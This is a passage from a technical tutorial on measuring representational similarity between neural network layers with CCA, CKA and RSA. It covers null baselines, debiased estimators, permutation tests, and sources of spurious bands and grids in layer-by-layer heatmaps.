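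| Summary | Two trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 largest correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same two layers score from 0.41 to 0.96, depending on the method. Averaging only the largest correlations gives the highest score, but it also more than doubles the score for random numbers, because it selects correlations that are high by chance. SVCCA separates the trained networks from the random numbers most clearly, but the user has to choose how many directions to keep. The 20 kept here account for only about half of the summed singular values, far below 99%.

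The tutorial describes SVCCA and PWCCA as heuristics and warns that small directions can be meaningful in some networks, such as those whose units saturate. The BERT experiment in the section on RSA and CKA supports that warning, because deleting small components lowered a classifier's accuracy.

### The same two features at different scales

A two-feature example shows most clearly how these indexes differ. Two layers hold the same two uncorrelated features, f and g. In the first layer, f has variance 100 and g has variance 1. In the second, f has variance 1 and g has variance 100.

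| Index | Score | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean or mean squared | 1 | Both features correlate perfectly |
| PWCCA | 1 | Any weighted average of 1 and 1 is 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of the summed singular values | 1 | The larger feature has 10/11, or 91%, so both stay |
| SVCCA, 99% of the variance | 0 | The larger feature has 100/101, or 99.01%, so one layer keeps only f and the other only g |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 | (100 × 1 + 1 × 100)/(100² + 1²) |

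CCA and CKA differ only because CCA whitens the layers, which sets all the variances to 1. For layers of equal width, mean squared CCA is the linear CKA of the whitened layers.

The argument from the section on invariance supports CCA's score here too. The next layer can compensate for the change by multiplying one weight by ten and dividing the other by ten. In a trained network, the next layer's weights may already compensate for scale this way, so a feature's variance is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. A score of 0.02 would also make the two layers look nearly unrelated, although they contain exactly the same features.

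However, the layers behave differently when nothing compensates for scale. Two inputs that differ only in f are far apart in the first layer and close together in the second, so a search for the most similar images would return different results in each. A classifier trained by gradient descent would tend to learn from f first in the first layer and from g first in the second.

Kornblith and colleagues compared the encoders of ten translation transformers trained from different seeds and found a consistent difference in scale. These models multiply each unit by a learned factor before the attention and MLP steps. After this multiplication, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern in which attention steps resembled one another, as did MLP steps. CCA gives identical scores before and after the multiplication, so it could not show the pattern.

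Kornblith and colleagues describe a regularized version of CCA that replaces each eigenvalue λ with λ/(λ + κ). At κ = 0 it equals CCA for layers of equal width, and as κ grows it approaches CKA. For the two features, with eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the score is 0.80 at κ = 1 and 0.20 at κ = 10. They consider this version less useful for exploration because the user must choose κ, and that choice can largely determine the result. Reporting CCA and CKA together seems more informative. If the probe set is large enough for CCA to work, a high CCA with a low CKA suggests that two layers hold similar information in different proportions.

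### When a layer is as wide as the probe set

The width theorem of Kornblith and colleagues, summarized in the section on invariance, applies to CCA. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows and p columns, both of rank n, which requires p to be at least n. If a similarity index s satisfies s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) whenever A is invertible, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

The proof constructs a matrix A that turns X into Y.

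1. The n rows of X are independent vectors in p dimensions. Add p − n further rows so that the result, X′, is square and invertible. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y.
4. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Any n independent vectors span the whole n-dimensional space, so all layers of this kind span the same subspace. Centering removes one dimension, as *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) notes, so n − 1 independent units are enough.

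For CCA the common score is 1. Consider a language model with 12 layers of 768 units and a probe set of 500 sentences, with one row per sentence. If the activation matrices have full rank, every canonical correlation is 1, and so are all 144 entries of the within-model matrix. The same is true for an untrained copy of the model and for the cross-model matrix between the two. If only one layer in a network is this wide, its row and column still contain only 1s, because its subspace includes the subspaces of all the other layers.

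PWCCA has the same problem, although the theorem does not cover it directly because it is not invariant to all linear maps. It is a weighted average of the canonical correlations, so when they are all 1, it is also 1. SVCCA avoids the problem only if far fewer than n directions capture 99% of the variance. Indexes that are invariant only to rotation and scaling, such as CKA, can still distinguish wide layers.

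CCA scores rise gradually towards this limit. In the four-input example, the first canonical correlation had to be 1, because centering four inputs leaves three dimensions, and two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line. More generally, even after shuffling the rows of one layer to remove any real relation, the mean squared CCA is still p₂/(n − 1) on average, where p₂ is the width of the wider layer. For 500 units, that is 0.05 with 10,000 inputs and 0.50 with 1,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance score of CKA grows similarly with width.

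The notebook.community tutorial recommends using five to ten times as many inputs as units. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* left SVCCA and PWCCA out of several experiments because the results varied between random batches and the decomposition sometimes failed, most often when the number of units was close to the number of inputs.

### Convolutional layers

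Convolutional layers, common in image networks, make the width problem hard to avoid. For each image, such a layer outputs a block of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. There are three common ways to turn this output into the table of rows and columns that CCA needs. notebook.community's *002 CCA for Convolutional Layers* uses a layer with 64 channels on a 16 by 16 grid, recorded on 1,000 images.

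| Treatment | Rows | Columns | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions as examples | 256,000 | 64 | Both layers need the same grid |
| Flattening | 1,000 | 16,384 | Far more columns than rows |
| Averaging over positions | 1,000 | 64 | Discards where each channel responded |

Treating positions as examples makes sense because a channel responds to a different patch of the image at each position. It also provides many rows, although neighbouring patches overlap, so 256,000 rows provide less evidence than 256,000 separate images would. Raghu and colleagues use this approach to compare the same layer across seeds or training steps. Within one network, the grid usually shrinks with depth, so the method cannot compare every pair of layers unless the smaller grids are first interpolated to the size of the larger ones.

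For layers at different depths, Raghu and colleagues recommend flattening, which makes every channel at every position a separate column. In this example, the width theorem then applies, so plain CCA would return 1 for any two such layers of full rank.

Flattening is also slow, so Raghu and colleagues first apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel's grid as a sum of wave patterns. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image and the layers wrap around at the edges, different wave patterns are uncorrelated, so one comparison of 16,384 columns splits into 256 comparisons of 64 columns each. Ordinary image sets meet these conditions only approximately.

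Morcos and colleagues average each channel over all positions. This works for any pair of layers and keeps the table narrow, so it is the simplest choice for a full within-model matrix. However, it can give identical averages to a channel that responds to an edge on the left of an image and one that responds to the same edge on the right.

The same question arises for language models, with tokens (words or parts of words) in place of grid positions. Kornblith and colleagues treated each token as an example for their transformers, so 3,000 sentences gave them 75,804 rows. Every layer of a standard transformer has the same token positions, so this approach can compare every pair of layers without interpolation.

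## Choices and errors in computing the layer-by-layer matrix

To make a heatmap, the researcher chooses a similarity index, which inputs to use, where in each layer to record activations, and how to turn a sequence of tokens into one row of the activation matrix. With too few inputs, even layers with nothing in common can score highly.

### The procedure

1. Choose a probe set of the kind of input that the conclusion will be about. For CCA and ordinary CKA, it needs many more inputs than the layers have units.
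2. Choose where to record, such as the running sum after each layer or the update that the layer adds to it. Use the same place in every layer.
3. In a language model, choose whether each row holds one token, such as the last, or an average over tokens.
4. Subtract each column's mean.
5. Compute the index for every pair of layers. If the index is symmetric, the pairs above the diagonal are enough.
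6. Estimate two kinds of error: the score that unrelated layers would get (the null baseline), and how much the scores would vary with a different sample of inputs.

The choice of where to record activations can create or remove a pattern in the matrix. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) reports heatmaps that include every intermediate step of its image networks, so they have far more rows than the networks' stated depth. The heatmaps of the smaller networks look like checkerboards because activations after a residual connection resemble one another more than they resemble activations inside the blocks. A researcher who recorded only after the residual connections would not see the checkerboard.

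The choice of token also matters. In most current language models, a token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token of a prompt reflects the whole prompt. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and compared its final layer with an image model's representations of the pictures. Averaging over the prompt's tokens gave a CKA of 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near its end. Averaging over the 128 tokens of the model's reply gave 0.410. These scores compare two models, so they don't show how much the choice of token would change a matrix comparing one model's layers. Generated tokens also complicate later comparisons between models, because each model writes a different text.

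### How high unrelated layers score

The null baseline of mean squared CCA, given in the section on CCA, is p/(n − 1) for two layers of p units compared on n inputs. After centering and whitening, a layer with p independent units is a set of p perpendicular columns of length 1 in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The squared canonical correlations of two layers add up to the sum of all squared inner products between their columns. Randomly shuffling one layer's rows removes any relation between the layers, so each of its columns then has, on average, a fraction p/(n − 1) of its squared length inside the other layer's subspace. The p columns together contribute p²/(n − 1), and dividing by p gives the mean. With 500 units and 2,000 inputs the baseline is 0.25, and it reaches 1 when p = n − 1, the limit that the width theorem describes.

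A layer is isotropic, meaning that it varies equally in every direction, if its units are uncorrelated and their activations are normally distributed with variance 1. For two unrelated layers of this kind with d units each, Gröger and colleagues prove that the squared covariances between one layer's units and the other's add up to d²/(n − 1) on average. The numerator of linear CKA adds up squared inner products instead, which are (n − 1)² times the squared covariances, so it averages (n − 1)d².

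The denominator compares each layer with itself. Its d(d − 1) pairs of different units contribute n − 1 each, as before. The d pairs of a unit with itself contribute (n − 1)(n + 1) each, because their inner products are large. The total is

d(d − 1)(n − 1) + d(n − 1)(n + 1) = d(n − 1)(n + d)

Dividing the numerator by this total leaves

linear CKA ≈ d/(n + d)

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula that reduces to practically the same expression, d/(n + d + 1), when the widths are equal.

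| Units per layer | Inputs | Mean squared CCA | Linear CKA, isotropic layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 768 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If a network's layers differ in width, the baseline varies between entries of the layer-by-layer matrix. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. By their formula, CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 across this range, even though the matrices are unrelated. A heatmap could show a similar gradient for a network whose layers get wider with depth.

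The layers of one network are rarely unrelated, but the bias affects related layers too. Gröger and colleagues construct two isotropic layers that share a signal and prove that their CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and n stays fixed, however weak the signal is. If c is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the score in their example is about

(nc + d)/(n + d)

The computed CKA is a weighted average of the true CKA and 1. With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 is computed as 0.85, and the whole range from 0 to 1 shrinks to between 0.80 and 1. The heatmap is then bright everywhere, with little contrast between similar and dissimilar layers.

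Real layers usually have a lower CKA baseline because most of their variance lies in a few directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure this with the participation ratio,

γ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. If d components have equal variance, γ is d, and if one component has nearly all the variance, γ is close to 1. Repeating the derivation with unequal variances puts γ in place of d, so the baseline for two layers with the same γ becomes γ/(n + γ). The layer from the section on RSA and CKA, with one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, has a γ of only 3.9. With 1,000 inputs its baseline is 0.004, compared with 0.09 for 100 equal components.

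CCA gets no such reduction, because whitening makes all the variances equal. Even for CKA, width matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of trained vision transformers on the same 1,024 images and found that the CKA score expected by chance rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88). In their tests, RSA's chance score stayed near zero at every width, because RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the mean distance.

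### Debiased and minibatch CKA

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bias in CKA comes from comparing each input with itself. The diagonal entries of a Gram matrix are never negative, so the products of two layers' diagonal entries add to the score even when the layers are unrelated. In the isotropic example, these n products make up nearly the whole numerator.

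The remedy is to leave them out. The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, an estimate of a quantity called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Nguyen and colleagues use an unbiased estimator of it that Le Song and colleagues published in 2012. With K̃ and L̃ as the two Gram matrices after setting their diagonals to zero, and 1 as a column of ones, it is

HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

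The first term adds up the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two do the centering. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator:

debiased CKA = HSIC₁(K, L) / √(HSIC₁(K, K) · HSIC₁(L, L))

Correcting for bias lowers the score from 0.974 to 0.924 for the four inputs A to D from the section on RSA and CKA. With the correction, unrelated layers score about zero on average, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

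Nguyen and colleagues also needed the estimator because ordinary CKA requires holding the activations for the whole dataset in memory, which is difficult for large networks. Their minibatch CKA computes the three HSIC₁ values on batches of 256 images, averages each value over all batches, and then computes the CKA ratio from the averages. They passed over the test set ten times, with new random batches each time.

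The method works because HSIC₁ is an average over sets of four different inputs. Every such set is equally likely to land in one batch, so the expected value of the batch average is the full-dataset value, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average converges to that value as the number of passes grows. Averaging ordinary CKA over batches doesn't work, because more batches reduce the variance of the average but not its bias. Two unrelated isotropic layers of 4,096 units would score 4,096/(256 + 4,096), or 0.94, in every batch of 256 inputs.

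A different bias arises when a researcher records only some of a layer's units. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is too low in this case, by a factor of about 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/q) if both layers have the same γ and q recorded units. In a case like their synthetic test, with a γ of 300 and 200 recorded units, two perfectly aligned populations would score about 0.40. Their estimator also leaves out comparisons of a unit with itself. It is mainly useful for brain recordings, because researchers can normally record every unit of an artificial network, but the same bias occurs if they sample units to save memory.

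These corrections still leave a small bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They study a squared distance between centered Gram matrices that does have one, but unlike CKA, this distance depends on the scale of the activations, so it would treat layers that differ only in scale as different.

### The permutation null

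Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any index. It estimates the baseline from the data by shuffling which input goes with which row.

1. Compute the score s for the two layers as usual.
2. Put the rows of one activation matrix in a random order and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores together, and take the score at the 95% position as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
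4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.
5. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace it with 0 if it is negative.

Shuffling keeps each layer's width and variances but breaks the link between the layers. In the example above, a true CKA of 0.25 appeared as 0.853, and unrelated layers scored 0.804. If the threshold τ were exactly 0.804, the calibrated score would be (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.25, the true value. The actual threshold is slightly higher than the average shuffled score, so calibrated scores come out slightly low. In experiments by Gröger and colleagues, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

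For a whole matrix, each shuffle should apply the same new order of inputs to all the layers on one axis. This takes little compute with CKA, because the Gram matrices only need reordering. Gröger and colleagues report 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for 200 shuffles on an older graphics card. CCA takes longer because each shuffle needs a new decomposition. A researcher who reports only the best-matching pair of layers must also correct for having picked it from many pairs.

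The p-value from a permutation test has little use when comparing layers within one network. Each layer computes its output from the layers before it, so nearly every pair will have a significant p-value. The shuffled scores are still useful as a zero point for the colour scale.

Shuffling rows to compute a baseline assumes that the rows are interchangeable. Tokens from one sentence or frames from one video violate this assumption because they resemble one another in every layer. Shuffling them individually breaks up the groups and can make the baseline too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data, such as moving whole groups.

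### Inputs that already resemble one another

Similarity among the inputs can also raise scores, and more inputs or better estimators do not remove this effect. Two photographs of blue sky have similar pixels, so the early layers of almost any image network represent them similarly. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat this input similarity as a confounder, a common cause that makes two layers look alike. The permutation null cannot detect it, because shuffling breaks the layers' shared link to the inputs along with any other correspondence between the layers.

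Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on another image set. Their correction lowered the first score to 0.43 and the second to 0.72. These comparisons used only 20 images and the ordinary estimator, so finite-sample bias may have contributed to the 0.99.

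The correction is a regression. If K is a layer's Gram matrix and K⁰ is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, it finds the multiple of K⁰ that fits K best and subtracts it:

α = Σᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

dK = K − αK⁰

After doing this for both layers, Cui and colleagues set any negative eigenvalues of the remainders to zero, rescale them and compute CKA. For RSA, they subtract input distances from layer distances in the same way and correlate the remainders.

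| Pair of images | Squared distance, inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 1, remainder | Layer 2, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The best-fitting α is 2 for both layers. The two layers' original distances correlate at 0.6, but their remainders correlate at −1. The original distances correlate positively because both layers place the items in the first two pairs further apart than those in the last two, a difference already present in the inputs.

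Cui and colleagues also tested whether the correction helps tell trained networks from random ones. They compared a network trained on one image set with 50 networks trained on another, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the pairs, depending on how they made the random networks, and the corrected version identified all of them. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers really differ, because the two image sets contain different classes. They also acknowledge that linear regression may fail to remove the influence of the inputs in those layers.

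Whether to subtract input similarity depends on the research question. If two early layers both preserve the arrangement of the pixels, they represent the inputs alike, and a high score from ordinary CKA is correct. The corrected score measures what the layers share beyond that, which is closer to what training has added. For text, the researcher must also choose a numerical description of the raw input, and that choice determines which similarities the correction removes.

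### Uncertainty over inputs

A score from 1,000 photographs estimates the score for all photographs of that kind. Schütt and colleagues argue that a conclusion about new inputs needs an error estimate that treats the probe set as a random sample. They use the bootstrap, which draws n inputs from the probe set with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed scores estimates the sampling error. To test whether layer 5 is closer to layer 6 than to layer 7, a researcher should use the same draw for all three layers each time and look at the spread of the difference between the two scores.

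Each bootstrap draw contains some inputs more than once. Two copies of an input have a distance of zero in every layer, which makes the layers look more alike, so Schütt and colleagues leave these entries out of the RSA comparison. Debiased CKA has the same problem, because HSIC₁ removes only the diagonal. A draw has on average n − 1 off-diagonal entries for pairs of copies, almost as many as the n diagonal entries it removes, so most of the bias would return.

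Xiong and colleagues also recommend the bootstrap for their distance, but warn that it is unreliable when the distance is near zero. Neighbouring layers often have nearly identical representations, so the distance between them is often near zero.

The bootstrap does not account for switching to a different kind of input, which can affect the results much more. Cui and colleagues added six levels of noise to a trained network's weights and checked whether CKA reliably ranked each version as closer to the original than the next noisier one. It did so in 65% of cases across different inputs of the same kind, but in only 18% across 19 kinds of image corruption. Subtracting input similarity raised these figures to 80% and 29%.

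### What a published matrix should report

Readers often cannot tell which version of an index a study used. Murphy and colleagues point to several studies of brains and networks that used CKA without specifying the debiased version. A published matrix should come with the following information:

- the source of the probe set, the number of rows, and whether several rows come from the same image or text
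- the place of recording, the width of each layer, and the rule for choosing or averaging tokens
- any processing besides centering, such as the clipping of extreme activations and scaling of rows to equal length that Wang and colleagues apply
- the exact index, including the distance and correlation for RSA, the directions kept for SVCCA, the source of the weights for PWCCA, and the estimator and batch size for CKA
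- the scores of shuffled pairs, and an error estimate for any difference that the conclusions depend on
- the range of the colour scale, since a scale from 0.8 to 1 can make small differences look large

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives much of this information in one paragraph. It compares layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units on 25,000 inputs, names the unbiased estimator, and reports that shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054.

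## Bands and grids in the layer-by-layer matrix

Some patterns in a heatmap come from the network's architecture and would appear whatever the network had learned. The two most common are a bright band along the diagonal and a regular grid. Comparing the heatmap with one from an untrained copy of the network helps separate these patterns from the effects of training.

### The bright band along the diagonal

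In a within-model matrix, the entries next to the diagonal compare each layer with the next. These entries tend to be high because each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer. Residual connections usually make them higher still, because each layer's output is its input plus an update.

How high they are depends on the size of the update. Studies of language models often measure this with the cosine similarity between a token's state h before a layer and its state h + u after it. Cosine similarity pairs unit 1 with unit 1, which makes sense along a residual stream because all its states share one order of units. If the update u is perpendicular to h and r times as long, then

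cos(h, h + u) = 1/√(1 + r²)

If an update is perpendicular to the state and a third as long, the cosine between the states before and after it is 0.95. Even without any learning, updates can be nearly perpendicular to the state, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. If every layer adds a random update 40% as long as the current state, the cosine is about 0.93 between neighbouring layers, 0.48 between layers ten apart and 0.11 between layers thirty apart. The heatmap then has a bright diagonal that fades smoothly.

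Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured the band in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model with 32 layers. Such a model starts from a text with masked tokens and fills them in over repeated passes, called denoising steps. Over 64 steps on each of ten school maths problems, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers averaged 0.930. The first layer changed its input much more than the later layers did. Similarity fell gradually with the distance between layers, and linear CKA also gave a strong diagonal band.

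Training affects where the band is brightest. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, with Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B. Qwen2.5-7B is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. Dream-7B is a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights. In LLaDA, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers stayed above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13 and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and its similarity already dipped in layers 2 to 6. Dream-7B followed Qwen2.5 closely despite its diffusion training, so a model's starting weights can matter more than its later training objective. Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's plateau to diffusion training from scratch, but their evidence for this is a single model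 that differs from Qwen2.5 in more than its objective.

The width of the band also depends on the similarity index. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) computed two matrices for each of two vision transformers, one with CKA and one with a Pearson correlation that pairs the units one to one. Adjacent layers had an average Pearson correlation of 0.81 in the smaller model and 0.84 in the larger. In the smaller model, the first and last representations had a Pearson correlation of 0.05 but a CKA of 0.58. Pairs of layers that were more similar by one index were mostly more similar by the other (correlation 0.89), so the CKA heatmap had much the same pattern with a wider band.

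Residual connections don't guarantee a bright band in a CKA matrix, even if every update is smaller than the state it changes. Suppose a state has 768 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and the next layer adds an unrelated update along a single direction. An update with 22% of the state's total variance lowers CKA to 0.16, while the average cosine between the old and new states stays at about 0.9. An update spread evenly over all directions would need about five times the state's variance to lower CKA as much.

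### Small changes can matter

A bright band shows that each layer changes the representation little, as measured by the chosen index, but those small changes may still be important.

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) found cosine similarities above 0.95 between adjacent layers in the later part of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, for example in layers 23 to 28. They call these layers "idle" because, they argue, each adds little new information.

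The cosine alone cannot support that label, because it weights each unit by the size of its activation, regardless of how much the later layers use it. For example, a model might answer "yes" if the second unit of a two-unit state is positive and "no" if it is negative. A layer that changes the state from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1) then reverses the answer, even though the cosine between the two states is 0.9998.

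In LLaDA, small changes add up to better predictions. Zhong and colleagues passed the states of intermediate layers directly to the model's output step to see which tokens each layer would predict. They counted a token as right if it matched the model's final text, whether or not that text was correct. Early layers got few tokens right, and late layers got many more. In the later layers, an update was more likely to correct a wrong prediction than to spoil a right one.

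Zhong and colleagues also found that each update points partly towards the final state. This is weaker evidence, because the path from a layer's input to the final state is the sum of all the remaining updates, including the layer's own. Even unrelated updates would therefore point partly towards the final state. If 16 updates of equal length remain and all are perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine of 0.25 with their sum.

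Experiments that remove layers also show that similarity can be a misleading measure of importance. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that a layer can look irrelevant by cosine similarity even when removing it causes a large drop in performance. Across three models and ten tasks, cosine similarity misjudged a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases, including small errors. The errors were substantial in 53.6% of cases, which is the more useful figure.

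Similarity gives some information about what layers do. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) measures coordination between two layers, meaning the part of their computation that they produce only together. In all seven of its models, more similar pairs of layers tended to have weaker coordination, with correlations between −0.66 and −0.19. But two similar layers may perform different computations, and two layers with weak coordination may each contribute something the model needs.

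### Grids from residual blocks

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found a grid in the CKA matrix of ResNet-62, a residual network they had trained to classify small photographs. The odd-numbered layers they recorded were inside a residual block, and the even-numbered layers came after the block had added its update to its input.

The states after the addition resemble one another because they share most of the terms in the running sum. A block uses its internal activations to compute its update but does not pass them on unchanged, because the next block takes the sum as its input.

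A made-up example with three blocks shows how this produces a grid. States after the addition have a similarity of 0.9 if they are one block apart and 0.8 if two apart. Every other pair of different recordings has a similarity of 0.3.

| | Inside 1 | After 1 | Inside 2 | After 2 | Inside 3 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
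| Inside 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Inside 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| After 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |

Along the row "After 1", high and low values alternate. The low values come from recordings at a different place, while the representation after each block changes steadily. A reader who expects similarity to decline with distance could mistake the alternation for the network repeatedly returning to an earlier representation.

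Plotting the two kinds of recording separately removes the grid. The three "After" rows and columns form a smooth band (1, 0.9, 0.8), and the three "Inside" rows and columns are uniformly low off the diagonal. Kornblith and colleagues made separate plots for ResNet-62, and a coarser pattern remained, in which layers that process the image at the same resolution were more similar to one another than to layers at other resolutions. The architecture fixes where the resolution changes, so the position of these boundaries doesn't show what the network learned.

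Transformers can also produce a grid if a researcher records the output of each attention and MLP step before the network adds it to the residual stream. The checkerboard in Kornblith and colleagues' translation models is an example. A grid that repeats once per block is therefore a reason to check where in the block the activations were recorded. If the grid disappears when all the recordings come from the same point in each block, it was caused by the choice of recording points.

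### Untrained networks as a control

An untrained copy of the network has the same layers, widths and residual connections, and can process the same probe set. If its matrix has the same band or grid, the pattern isn't evidence of learning. If the matrices differ, training has changed how the layers relate, though the difference alone doesn't show what the network learned.

Without this control, a reader can mistake the direction of training's effect. In all four models of *Logic Before Language*, similarity between layers was uniformly high early in training on text. Later it fell between distant layers, and distinct groups of layers appeared. Someone who saw only the final matrix might think training had produced the remaining similarity, when it had reduced similarity between distant layers. The same mistake is possible when comparing models, since the untrained language models in *Convergence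 Without Understanding* were more alike than the trained ones.

The untrained control network must start from the same kind of random weights as the trained network did. If a design sets every residual update to zero at the start, all the states in the residual stream are identical and the untrained matrix contains only 1s. A design that starts with large updates may have a narrow band. Several seeds are better than one, because a single random network may be unusual.

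Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019), in *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*, used untrained and partly trained networks as controls. Their networks had nine convolutional and three fully connected layers and learned to recognize speech sounds in English or Dutch. They compared layers on a probe set of an hour of English speech from 60 speakers, using RV2, which is linear CKA without the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Leaving out the diagonals makes the index less sensitive to the size of the probe set. The matrix comparing an untrained network's layers with each other, and the matrices comparing them with the layers of trained networks, had roughly the same patterns that Kornblith and colleagues had found in image networks.

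For the partly trained networks, Thompson and colleagues left the first few layers at their random starting values and trained only the rest. Accuracy declined gradually as they left more layers random, and came close to zero only when they trained just the last layer. They expected the full network's processing to be spread evenly across the trained layers. In a network with four random layers, the fifth layer would then resemble a very early layer of the fully trained network, and each later layer would resemble one slightly further on.

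The matrices comparing these networks with a fully trained one didn't fit that prediction. With four random layers, the fifth layer's similarity to the fully trained network was spread across layers 2 to 6, while each later layer was most similar to its counterpart or a near neighbour. So the first trained layers seemed to compensate most for the random ones. When only the last few fully connected layers were trained, they resembled no layer of the fully trained network, though the network could still do the task to some extent.

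Based on these results, Thompson and colleagues suggest that the fixed inputs and targets constrain the layers closest to them. If the late layers' representations depended instead on features learned in the first four layers, leaving those four layers random should have changed the late representations substantially.

### Comparing layers with their own final state

The rows of a layer-by-time matrix are a network's layers at one point in training, and the columns are its layers at the end of training. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to make such matrices for a convolutional network and a residual network, both trained on small photographs. They compared each network at 0%, 35%, 75% and 100% of training with its final version. The matrix at 100% is the ordinary within-model matrix, because its rows and columns both come from the fully trained network.

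The diagonal of the earlier matrices compares each layer with its own final state. It brightened from the input end upwards, though the very top layers did not follow this order. The residual network's matrices also had stripes, which Raghu and colleagues attribute to skip (residual) connections.

Each matrix compares a network's layers partway through training with the same network's layers at the end. A bright diagonal at 35% of training means that each layer's representation is already similar to its final one in that run. The layers of a second network, trained from another seed, could converge in the same order but end with different representations.

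Part of the bottom-up order would arise even if the weights of all layers settled at the same time, because a layer's activations depend on its own weights and on those of every layer below it. If all the weights are still changing at a similar rate, the tenth layer's activations reflect changes in ten layers, while the first layer's reflect changes in only one. The tenth layer's activations will therefore usually be further from their final state, even though its weights are no further from their final values than the first layer's are.

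Differences in starting similarity can also mislead. If an early layer's similarity to its final state rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while a late layer's rises from 0.1 to 0.55, both have covered half the distance to 1, even though the early layer looks much more settled. The matrix at 0% of training contains these starting scores, so it serves as the untrained control for later matrices.

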